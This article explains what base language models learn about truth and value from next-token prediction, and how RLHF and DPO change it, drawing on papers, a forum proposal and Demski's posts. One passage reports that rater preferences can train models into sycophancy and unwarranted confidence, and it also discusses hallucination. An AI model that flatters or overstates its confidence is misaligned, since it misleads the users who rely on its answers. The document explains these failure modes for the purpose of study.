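# Truth and preference in base language models, and what preference training changes

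## Base models, preference training, and what truth and preference mean here

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts text well. The result is a base model. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers use human ratings of answers only in post-training.

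The text itself, however, is full of judgements. People write to report what happened, but also to complain, recommend, plead and sell. A base model learns from all of this through one training signal, which doesn't label sentences as reports or wishes.

### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates the task with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training is meant to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows in the text. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if that word is "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it is "that". An algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss over many such positions.

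This loss rewards a model for matching frequencies, and it punishes exaggeration. Suppose a phrase occurs a hundred times in the training text, and "all" follows it seventy times. A model that gives "all" a probability of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. Raising the probability of "all" to 0.9 makes the average worse, at 0.76, because the thirty exceptions become very costly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general form:

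$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta) + \text{const}$$

Here $P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the training text, $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ. It is zero only when they are identical. The formula has no term for truth or goodness.

The formula specifies what a network should predict but not how, and predicting well takes a great deal of knowledge. A model needs some arithmetic to continue "The square root of 4 is", and it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf to continue "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Jurafsky and Martin also give the example "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to associate professors with men. A model learns mathematical truths and social habits in the same way, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

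### The stages after pretraining

A base model continues text, and the text that follows a question is not always an answer. In the University of New Mexico's teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026), the prompt "List three causes of World War I." led the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, to produce what looks like a page from a homework-help website, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps.

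Developers usually begin to change this with supervised fine-tuning. People write examples of good replies, and the model learns to predict them with the same loss as before. The only change is the text, which is now a small, selected collection of helpful answers instead of a broad sample of the web.

Preference training works differently. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin the prompt is a request for help with embezzling money; the accepted answer declines, and the rejected one starts with fake expense reports. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on many such comparisons, so that it gives any answer a score for predicted human preference. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, while a penalty holds it near the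 model it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

In this expression, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that without such a penalty, the best policy puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer. In pretraining, by contrast, a model that did this would do badly on every text that continued differently. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that takes less compute, skips the reward model and raises the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones.

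Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. People still choose the tasks, but their preferences don't determine the reward. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers often leave out preference training for models meant for reasoning or agentic work, so a post-trained model has not necessarily had preference training.

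A "base" model may already have seen text much like post-training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a complete open pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI. It starts with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, an extension to long documents, and then example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. They deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining text to prepare the model for the later stages, although Olmo 3 Base met this material as text to predict. Developers also filter web text for quality before pretraining, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the filters often favour pages resembling Wikipedia and books. A base model's training data therefore usually reflects human judgements about which writing is worth learning from, even though no rater has compared the model's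 answers.

### What a probability is a probability of

A base model outputs the probability of text. This is different from the probability of an event and from the model's confidence that a statement is true, although the values sometimes match. For example, the probability of a text about air travel can be very different from the probability of the event it describes.

Flights almost never end in accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one for every 759,646 flights, and eight of the accidents were fatal. Very few of the other flights gave anyone a reason to write. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, set crash statistics for the United States in 2006 beside phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text of the same period:

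| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions of crashes in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Per crash, planes got roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as cars. The comparison is imprecise because web pages from 2006 also discuss older crashes and crashes abroad, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

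A base model that matched this text perfectly would correctly predict what people write, but its stories would contain far more plane crashes than a representative sample of flights. The model may still have learned the true rate, because IATA's figure also appears in text. It could then correctly complete a sentence about accidents per million flights while still writing too many crashes into its stories. Wagner and Abend distinguish between reading the probabilities of a model's continuations and asking the model to state a probability in words. They argue that, of the common uses of language models, only the explicit statement is meant to give the frequency of events, and that it works only as well as the model can reason about something other than its own training text.

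The chance that a statement is true is different again. "The capital of France is Paris" is simply true, not true with some frequency, and a reader can be more or less sure of it. Wagner and Abend give an example in round figures, based on a survey of American adults: 80% of answers say the earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that reproduced this spread would say the earth is flat in about one reply in ten, perhaps with complete confidence. Those replies would be false even though the model's probabilities accurately reflected opinion.

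An answer can also be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with different probabilities, so a model's probability for an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every string that expresses it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated such sums by sampling many replies to each question and grouping them by meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence closely matched their accuracy, provided they answered in a word or a sentence without reasoning step by step first. For example, about 70% of the answers they gave with 70% confidence were right.

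Their explanation is based on the loss. If a model were 70% confident on a class of questions and right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its top answers, and pretraining tends to make improvements that are easy to learn. So text frequency can be a guide to truth where the text that follows a question mostly gives the right answer, as with trivia. Where most writers share a mistake, the same mechanism makes the model more likely to repeat it.

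### Whose preference

"Preference" is just as ambiguous. Authors' preferences show up in text in two ways. Authors sometimes state them, as when a customer writes that a pair of headphones is the best purchase of the year. Preferences also affect whether people write at all, since customers who feel nothing much about their headphones mostly don't review them. But people also write about things they care about and don't want, which is why plane crashes fill the news. The things a corpus over-represents are often things that matter to people, whether good or bad.

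Preference training uses the judgments of a particular group of people, who compare answers on a screen, often quickly and following written instructions. According to the University of New Mexico page, if raters prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, training pushes the model towards confidence even where a hedge would be more honest, and if they prefer agreement to correction, the model learns to agree. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. Raters can therefore reward answers that are not true, or that they would not want on reflection.

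Preference can also mean what the model itself tends to choose. Of these senses, this is the hardest to establish in a base model, because it writes in whatever voice the context suggests. It will follow "One star" with a complaint and "Five stars" with praise, and we learn little about the model from either. A tendency is worth attributing to the model when it persists across many contexts and wordings that do not themselves call for it.

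Value means how good or desirable something is by some standard, whoever holds it. A model could represent value accurately without having any preference of its own. For example, tracking how much a reviewer hates a product helps a model predict the rest of an angry review, but doesn't require the model to have any inclination to avoid the product.

### Looking inside a model

Besides a model's outputs, researchers can study its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers encode, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews what remains unsolved. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present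 in an easily read form, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, experimenters use steering. They add a direction to the activations, perhaps the average difference between true and false sentences, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers also look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, by disabling or swapping parts of the network to see which ones a behaviour depends on. All of these methods have to distinguish truth from likely text. "Paris is the capital of France" is both true and very common, so a probe that separates it from "Rome is the capital of France" may be detecting either truth or familiarity. Researchers can tell which only by testing sentences that are familiar but false, such as popular misconceptions, or true but unfamiliar, such as obscure facts.

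### The question

An exchange on an online forum raised the question of what a model learns about truth and value when its only task is to predict text. The question has three main answers. On the blend view, raw text teaches the model a single distribution that gives valued outcomes more probability than their true frequency warrants, and the model separates probability from value only with the help of preference data. On the faithful-record view, a base model learns how often texts occur, including wishful and exaggerated ones, so any slant in its output comes from the text it learned from. On the separate-variables view, learning to predict text well leads a model to form distinct internal representations of what is true and what is good, even before preference training.

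## The view that raw text teaches a blend

The blend view comes from a short comment in that forum exchange, which proposed a new way to train language models. The commenter remarked in a parenthesis that an ordinary base model "learns something inbetween" probability and value, because it sees raw text and no preference data. The commenter reported no experiment and gave no argument for the remark. The view is still worth taking seriously, because both quantities are exactly defined and a decent argument for it can start from how people choose what to write.

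### Probability, value and shouldness

The two quantities come from a theory of rational choice that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. As London and Mohseni (2025) explain in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, the theory treats the states of the world that a person is unsure about, the acts she can choose and the outcomes she cares about all as propositions, whereas other theories keep the three separate. It gives every proposition both a probability and a desirability, including "it will storm on Saturday" and "we will stay at home on Saturday". The theory suits text well, since a sentence can describe a state, an act or an outcome.

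For an event $E$, let $P(E)$ be its probability and $V(E)$ its expected utility, which is how good things would be on average if $E$ happened. Shouldness is the product of the two:

$$Q(E) = P(E)\,V(E)$$

Suppose a family is planning a trip for Saturday and the weather can turn out in three ways:

| Weather | Probability P | Value V | Shouldness Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| Cloud | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
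| Storm | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Now take the event "cloud or storm". Its probability is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, because the two can't both happen. Its value is not 0.8 + 0.3. It is the average of the two values, weighted by how likely each is, which comes to 0.6. London and Mohseni list this as one of the theory's axioms: the value of "A or B", where A and B exclude each other, lies between the value of A and the value of B. The formula for the average is

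$$V(A \cup B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

The denominator is $P(A \cup B)$. Multiplying both sides by it gives $Q(A \cup B) = Q(A) + Q(B)$, so shouldness adds up as probability does. In the example, 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which is also 0.50 × 0.6. Dividing shouldness by probability gives back the value, $V = Q/P$, for any event with a probability above zero. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms guarantee that a ratio of two additive measures represents a person's preferences among events, though more than one pair can fit the same preferences.

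Shouldness is interesting for language models because it is additive. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among the possible continuations of a text. The Q column in the table also sums to 1, so a language model could in principle output shouldness instead of probability. It could not output V that way, because the value of a group of continuations is the average of their values, not the sum.

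This only works if all the utilities are positive. If some are negative, adding a large enough constant to every utility makes them positive without changing which outcomes the family prefers. But the size of the constant affects the result. Adding 9 to each value in the table and rescaling changes the Q column to about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, which is nearly the P column. How far shouldness departs from probability therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

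As a text grows longer and adds detail, its probability falls. The commenter expected shouldness to fall too, but value can rise or fall. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and disagree over who should have it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so some ways of sharing are much better than others. Suppose that "they share the orange" has a probability of 0.5 and a value of 1, and that there are two equally likely ways to share, with values of 1.6 and 0.4. If the text goes on to specify the better way, P drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and Q drops from 0.5 to 0.4, but V rises from 1 to 1.6.

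### Why one distribution would mix them

A base model gives each text a single probability. Suppose its stories about Saturday trips had sun 60% of the time, cloud 27% and storms 13%. These figures are halfway between the P and Q columns, but nobody could work out either column from them. The same figures would fit a family that doesn't care about the weather and lives somewhere sunnier. P and Q each contain two free numbers, since the third follows from the total, so together they contain four, while a single distribution over the weather contains only two. Wagner and Abend discuss a related conflict, in which people use a model's output probabilities both to estimate how often texts occur and to predict the right response.

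The counting argument is sound, but it applies to only one number per event, and a corpus contains many different sentences about the same event. "It stormed on 40 of the last 200 Saturdays" and "I hate camping in a storm" can both appear in the training text, and a model can learn from both. So the argument shows that you can't recover P and V from the frequency of storms in a model's stories, but the model may still have learned them separately elsewhere.

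The blend view also needs to explain why value would get into the frequencies, and the best candidate is that authors select what they write about. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 families take the Saturday trip, and 500 get sun, 300 get cloud and 200 get a storm. Afterwards, 14% of the families with sun, 8% of those with cloud and 3% of those with a storm post about the trip. That makes 100 posts, of which 70 describe sun, 24 cloud and 6 storms, the same percentages as in the Q column.

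More generally, if $w(E)$ is the average number of texts that people write each time $E$ happens, the share of texts about $E$ is

$$T(E) = \frac{P(E)\,w(E)}{\sum_{E'} P(E')\,w(E')}$$

where the sum runs over all the possible events. This has the same form as shouldness, with the rate of writing in place of utility. If people wrote about events in proportion to how good they were, a corpus would be a sample from Q. If the rate of writing rose with value but less steeply, the corpus would be somewhere between P and Q. A base model trained on it wouldn't have to make any mistake to learn the blend, because the frequencies in the text would already be blended.

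Authors also choose which sentences to write. Most published recipes combine ingredients that go well together, and most published code runs. Far more bad recipes and broken programs are possible than good ones, but people mostly don't write them, or throw them away. Editors reject some of what is left, readers copy and link to what they like, and developers filter the result. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, writing a sentence is itself a proposition with a probability and a desirability, and authors tend to do what they think best. A model that predicts authors well must therefore give higher probability to what they consider worth writing.

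Writers disagree about what is good. Fans of rival football teams, for example, each write more about the matches their own side won. Across the whole web these slants may roughly cancel, but slants that most writers share would not. If raw text does teach a blend, the blend would probably favour what nearly everyone wants and, where people disagree, the wishes of whoever writes the most.

### Where the argument from selection is weak

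People also write about what they dread. Suppose the families post about 10% of the sunny trips, 2% of the cloudy ones and 20% of the stormy ones, because a collapsed tent makes a good story. Then there are 50 posts about sun, 6 about cloud and 40 about storms. Storms are the worst outcome and make up 20% of the trips, yet they account for 42% of the posts. For storms, the probability P is 0.20 and the shouldness Q is 0.06, so 0.42 is well above both rather than between them.

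The crash counts that Gordon and Van Durme collected look like this second case. If the rate of writing measured desirability, these counts would imply that plane crashes are highly desirable. A defender of the blend view could say that the rate measures how much an event matters, whether good or bad. That is more plausible, but the defender would then have to drop the claim that valued outcomes get extra weight.

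The argument is stronger when it is about acts of writing. A journalist who reports a plane crash doesn't want planes to crash, but does think the report is worth publishing. Value enters the text through that judgement, and a base model will pick it up. But this is the value of writing something by the writer's own standards, and text that meets those standards can be false or harmful to the public. An advertisement for a useless pill is well worth writing for the company that sells the pill. A defender who takes this position can explain why authors' aims influence the frequencies in a corpus, but can no longer treat those frequencies as a rough measure of which outcomes people want.

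So the selection argument makes it nearly certain that value has some influence on text, but it doesn't establish the direction of that influence for any particular kind of event. Good outcomes are probably over-represented in holiday posts and product launches, and bad ones in news and complaints. Whether text over-represents good outcomes overall is an empirical question.

### Two models instead of one

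The commenter's main proposal was to train two language models, one for probability and one for shouldness, and to read utility from the difference between them. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. At any one position, a token's logit differs from its log-probability by an amount that is the same for every token, so subtracting one model's logits from the other's ranks the tokens by the ratio Q/P. For a next token $t$ after a text $x$,

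$$\log Q(t \mid x) - \log P(t \mid x) = \log V(xt) - \log V(x)$$

where $xt$ is the text with the token added. The difference measures how much the token improves or worsens the prospects that the text describes. With the figures in the table, and one token for each kind of weather, it is +0.34 for sun, −0.22 for cloud and −1.20 for storms.

The ratio is appealing partly because anything that affects both models equally cancels out. Length and rare words, for example, lower both a sentence's probability and its shouldness, so they don't affect the ratio. But a single model's log-probability can be high because a text is short, ordinary, true or pleasant, and you can't tell which from the number alone.

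The weakness is that the ratio compares two very small numbers. A paragraph might have a probability of $10^{-80}$, whose natural logarithm is about −184. If the paragraph describes something twice as good as average, its log-shouldness is higher by only 0.69. A 1% error in either model's log-probability would be more than twice that. Errors are worse for strange texts, which neither model has learned much about. If the models give a string of gibberish a probability of $10^{-300}$ and a shouldness of $10^{-290}$, its apparent utility is ten billion. A search for the text with the highest ratio would mostly find such errors. Researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it.

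The commenter anticipated the problem and suggested anchoring the system to a base model to keep it away from improbable texts with high apparent utility, but didn't specify how. One way would be the KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps a model near its starting point. Starting both models from the same base model might also help, because their shared errors would cancel in the subtraction.

It's less clear how to train the shouldness model, since nobody has a corpus sampled from Q. One could weight each text in the loss by its value. A text with a weight of 2 then has the same effect as one that occurs twice, and the model that minimises the loss gives each text a probability proportional to P × V.

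Developers of classifiers already use weights like these. If missing a case of a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, a developer can give each case five times the weight in training and recommend treatment for everyone who scores above 0.5. The developer can also train without weights and recommend treatment for everyone whose probability of disease is above one in six. A patient with a 20% chance of disease scores 0.56 on the weighted model and 0.20 on the unweighted one, and both methods lead to treatment. The 0.56 is a small example of a blend, because it combines the probability of disease with the harm of missing a case. A doctor who doesn't know the weight can't tell from the score whether the patient is likely to be ill or whether missing the disease would just be especially harmful.

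In theory the two methods lead to the same decisions, but *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that they can differ in practice. Training with preferences built in can give a model too little incentive to learn about parts of the range of possible beliefs. A model trained without them, whose users adjust their decisions afterwards, can then do better even when the evaluation uses the preference weights. This evidence concerns classifiers rather than language models, and it supports only the half of the proposal that keeps a probability model free of preferences. The shouldness model has preferences built in, so the same problem could affect it, and a preference-free probability model might work better with a separate estimate of value than with a shouldness model.

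The commenter also thought that preference training might have to be mixed into pretraining instead of added afterwards. On this view, pretraining builds the circuits a model uses to predict text, so preference data added only at the end mostly adjusts circuits that formed to predict the blend. With preference data throughout pretraining, the two models might develop different circuits, some suited to probability and others to shouldness. The commenter offered this only as a possibility, and later experiments with preference data in pretraining are relevant to parts of it.

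If raw text is already a blend, then a model trained on it is not a pure probability model either, and someone has to remove the value from it. The comment doesn't address this further difficulty. Preference data could help if people wrote about things in proportion to how much they liked them. In the first version of the Saturday trips, dividing the share of posts by the value of each kind of weather recovers the true frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. In the second version, where storms make good stories, the same correction puts storms at 76% of trips, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 42%. Recovering P requires either knowing what makes people write or having records that don't depend on it, such as a weather station's log, and judgements about which answer is better provide neither.

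### The analogy with Solomonoff induction

The commenter suggested that Solomonoff induction might express the idea more clearly. This is an idealised method of prediction. It combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. A program's length depends on the programming language, but the choice of language matters less as data accumulate.

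The commenter's version uses two languages, one for probability and one for shouldness. Suppose the shortest program that produces some outcome takes 30 bits in the probability language and 28 bits in the shouldness language. If we count only those programs and halve the weight for each extra bit, the outcome's ratio of shouldness to probability, Q/P, is 4. The difference between the languages, which Solomonoff induction ordinarily lets us ignore, here contains all the information about utility. A general-purpose language can run programs from any other using a translator of fixed length, so the ratio, and therefore utility, has a fixed upper bound. The analogy describes an ideal predictor and provides no evidence about what neural networks learn.

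### Can a predictor have values?

One might object that the idea is confused, because a perfect predictor of text has no values of its own to blend in. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, made a well-known version of this argument in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. According to the RLHF Book's summary, Janus argued that a base model simulates its training distribution and that the characters it generates are distinct from the model itself. For example, a character in a story may long for revenge without the model wanting it too.

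Defenders of the blend view can accept all of this. Their claim is about the numbers a model outputs, which can reflect people's values even if the model has none. Similarly, a family photo album contains more pictures of birthdays than of ordinary days because the family cares more about birthdays. Someone who used the album to estimate how often the family eats cake would guess too high. A base model could likewise over-represent outcomes that people value just by accurately modeling what they write.

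This answers the objection, but prediction also requires a model of the author, which an album doesn't have. According to the essay *LLMs roleplay characters*, a base model can only complete a text well if it works out who the author is and why that person would write it. A model that does this has begun to separate facts from motives. It can predict a mention of sun with 70% probability in a holiday post and 50% in a weather station's log. These are the Q and P values from the table, and the model has learned both without any preference data.

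A defender can reply that nothing in the training marks the log as the accurate one. A model that only predicts text might treat a weather log as one more style of writing, with its own typical frequencies, and never connect it with the holiday posts. That is plausible if the model can predict each kind of document equally well on its own, but much less plausible if keeping track of the actual weather makes both kinds easier to predict.

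## The opposing views: a faithful record of text, or separate inner variables

The blend remark appeared as a comment under a post by Abram Demski, who usually works on the theory of rational agents. Demski agrees that current language models mix things that should be kept separate, but thinks this happens because chat training spoils the accurate statistical model of text that pretraining produces. Other researchers doubt the blend for a different reason. They accept that a base model has only one output distribution, but think the model produces it by inferring several hidden variables, such as whether a source is reliable and whether an author approves.

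### A statistical model without handles

Demski makes the fullest case for base models in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, arguing that predicting the next token is already "a type of truth" because the text is real data about the world. Demski is responding to the common claim that base models merely predict tokens and that truthfulness has to come from later training.

Demski thinks the trouble starts when developers use this statistical model to build a chatbot. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for plausible news articles from 2030. The reply might extrapolate from real news, borrow from science fiction, or use whatever phrasing earned high ratings in training, and the user can't tell which. Each round of post-training has its own aim, so the final probabilities no longer describe any particular body of text.

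Demski suspects that the same cause makes AI fiction repetitive, as in its frequent use of the name "Elara", but cites no study of names. The usual KL penalty strongly discourages new behaviour but does little to prevent this loss of variety. If a base model chooses evenly among ten names and the trained model uses only one of them, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. The divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite, because the trained model gives the other nine names zero probability.

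Demski argues that base models contain a great deal of knowledge but lack "handles" for getting at it. A user can prompt a model with a headline and a date, but the model will also make inferences from the header's layout and from what the header omits. Demski would therefore label training documents with their type, author, date and topic, and train the model to answer queries in both directions, such as giving the date of a text or producing text that fits a date. A user could then ask for a news article from 2030, though Demski concedes that how the model would extrapolate is still uncertain, because no training text comes from 2030.

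The labels could also mislead the model. If most documents with a named author are academic papers, naming any author might make the model write like an academic. Demski wants the model to learn nothing from which labels are present, perhaps by having it infer the missing ones during training.

The two directions should also agree with each other by Bayes' rule. One reader doubted that this could work, because a model can work out from the date 10 January 2026 that the day is a Saturday and the moon is in its last quarter, but nobody can recover the date from those two facts. This isn't much of a problem for the proposal, because Bayes' rule only requires the right spread of probability over all the dates that fit, which are about two Saturdays a year.

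The same reader described an experiment that gives some support to the idea of handles. Researchers had a base model answer benchmark questions and, where it was least certain, replaced its tokens with ones from a post-trained model. Replacing fewer than 10% of the tokens made the base model perform about as well as the post-trained one. The replaced tokens were mostly connecting phrases rather than the substance of the answers, so the base model apparently had most of the knowledge it needed, although a few well-placed words can strongly influence the direction of an answer.

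The faithful-record view is about how well a base model's probabilities match text on average, and a model can do well by that standard and still invent many details. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that the training objective would lead to errors even if every training document were correct. One of its examples is the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which three popular models, all post-trained, got wrong. A model that has learned what dissertation titles look like, but not this one, will spread its probability over many plausible titles. Almost any title it then writes will be false, even if those probabilities fairly summarize what it has learned.

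### Dream, truth and good

Demski's earlier post, *Dream, Truth, & Good*, which prompted the blend remark, divides what people want from a language model into three layers. The "dream machine" extrapolates text of any kind, which is what pretraining teaches. The "truth machine" gives accurate answers, and the "good machine" gives answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Current post-training works on truth and goodness together and, as a side effect, makes the model worse at extrapolating text of any kind. For instance, when users ask the assistant Claude for fiction, Claude's own voice tends to appear in the story.

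The proposed remedy relies on author vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model learns for each author to help predict that author's words. Where a document has no named author, the model infers the vector from the text. Users could set the vector directly, mix two authors' vectors, or look for directions along which authors differ. If one of these directions corresponded to how much an author knows, the truth machine would be an imaginary author at the most knowledgeable end. Demski expects this to require some fine-tuning, which should leave the model able to write as other authors. The good machine would be another author who uses the truth layer to reason about what is good.

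This design differs from the commenter's pair of models for probability and shouldness. It treats truth and goodness as kinds of author and does not derive a utility by subtraction. Different users could also have different authors for truth or goodness, depending on the standards they accept.

A commenter objected that imitating a maximally knowledgeable author would lead a model to make more things up. If a model is continuing a text by an omniscient oracle, and someone asks the oracle how many fingers they are holding behind their back, the likely continuation is a number, such as "three", because an oracle would know. That number is probably wrong. The commenter thought the model should instead predict a writer who knows exactly what the model knows.

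Nobody replied to this objection in the comments, but the post contains part of an answer. Demski describes the truth-oriented author as real. It is the AI system in training, and he treats the extra fine-tuning as evidence about it. Such an author can't see behind anyone's back and should say so. But the model would have to learn this from examples in which the right reply is "I don't know", and moving further along a direction that separates ignorant human writers from learned ones wouldn't supply those examples. The objection therefore defeats the simple version of the truth machine. It also shows a limit of a faithful record of text, which can contain how knowledgeable people write without giving the model their knowledge.

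### Which probabilities the dispute is about

Wagner and Abend's analysis helps to pin down what the blend view and the faithful-record view disagree about. Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that people may want from a language model, and illustrate them with a biased coin. Suppose that the coin lands on heads 60% of the time, and that "heads" makes up 75% of the outcomes in text about coin tosses, because writers like the word:

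| Distribution | What it describes | Heads | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | What people write next | 75% | A base model continuing ordinary text |
| Response | The best answer to give | 100% | A model trained on instructions, answering a question |
| Event | How often things happen | 60% | A probability that a model states in words |

The response figure is 100% because someone who has to guess does best by always guessing heads, which is right 60% of the time. Guessing heads on only 60% of tosses would be right 52% of the time.

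The blend claim, which is about the completion distribution, attributes the gap between the 75% and the 60% to value, whereas the faithful-record view attributes it to how people write. Wagner and Abend mention that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Value is an unlikely cause here, since few people prefer green bananas. So evidence that a base model departs from the true frequency of events favours the blend view only if the departure follows what people value.

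A test can easily measure the wrong distribution. After "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should give "are" and "is" probabilities that match how often each follows that phrase in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model has to predict an answer, and people who answer such questions name the more common word. "Are" should then get a probability near 1. A base model can produce this response distribution without any post-training, by imitating people who answer questions. Tests for a blend should therefore use ordinary continuations, because a confident best guess may otherwise look like a preference.

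Wagner and Abend also describe the writer of a text as someone whose beliefs and desires both affect the words. A person who saw the coin land and wants to report it will write the outcome, while a person who didn't see it and wants to be right will write "heads". To predict the next word well, a model has to allow for both kinds of writer.

### Hidden variables behind one output

This is the starting point of the separate-variables view. Let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ the continuation, and $z$ the things the text doesn't state outright, such as who is writing and why. Then

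$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The left side is the single distribution a base model outputs. The right side is one way to compute it, by inferring $z$ from the text and then predicting what such a writer would say.

Inferring $z$ lowers the loss. Suppose half the documents in a corpus come from careful writers, who continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 95% of the time, and half from careless ones, who do so 45% of the time and otherwise write "Sydney". A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving "Canberra" 70% everywhere, for an average loss of 0.61. Recognising the kind of writer lowers the average to 0.44. The same reasoning applies to approval. A model that infers from a review's first lines that the critic hates the film will predict the rest better.

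Whether a text is favorable and whether it is accurate are also different variables. A paid promoter may praise a film and get everything about it wrong, while an honest critic who hates it may describe the plot correctly. A model that used a single score for how "good" a text is would confuse the two variables and predict both reviews worse.

A network need not store the variables separately, since it could have one internal code for each combination. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged the outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data revealed that there were five. Representing every combination takes 242 dimensions, while five separate codes take only 10 in total. The trained networks used about 10, with an independent set of directions in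 the activations for each process. A larger network, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

The separate code loses no information as long as the processes are independent once the tokens are known. When Shai and colleagues made the processes dependent, the networks still started with separate codes, even though this made their predictions worse, and they added dimensions only gradually. Truth and approval are surely not independent in human writing, because people tend to approve of claims they believe. By analogy, a language model might separate the two early in pretraining and connect them more closely later. Even then it wouldn't blend them in the sense at issue, because a code for every combination still distinguishes a true claim that the author dislikes from a false one that the author likes. However, the artificial processes had no meaning, so the experiment shows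 only that next-token training can favour this kind of separation.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, gave an early form of the view, restricted to truth. They proposed that a model can learn to distinguish truth from falsehood without labels because truthful writers resemble each other. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs, so a model can group them into one persona. It can then infer from a prompt whether this persona is writing, represent the result in its activations and continue the text accordingly. The hypothesis also holds that this works only if truthful writers have features in common.

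For the first part, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, so the results don't show what pretraining produces by itself. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and trained linear probes on its activations from before it began answering. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. That is modestly better than guessing.

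They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, as scored by an automatic judge. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. Since the training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions, Joshi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had switched the model to a truthful persona. Some of the gain may instead come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges found that the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

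The evidence for the second part comes from small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues invented operators with a true and a false meaning, so the same expression could equal 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. The equations were written by named agents. In one corpus, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group. Only the models trained on the first corpus reliably extended an agent's truthfulness to an operator that agent had not used in the training data.

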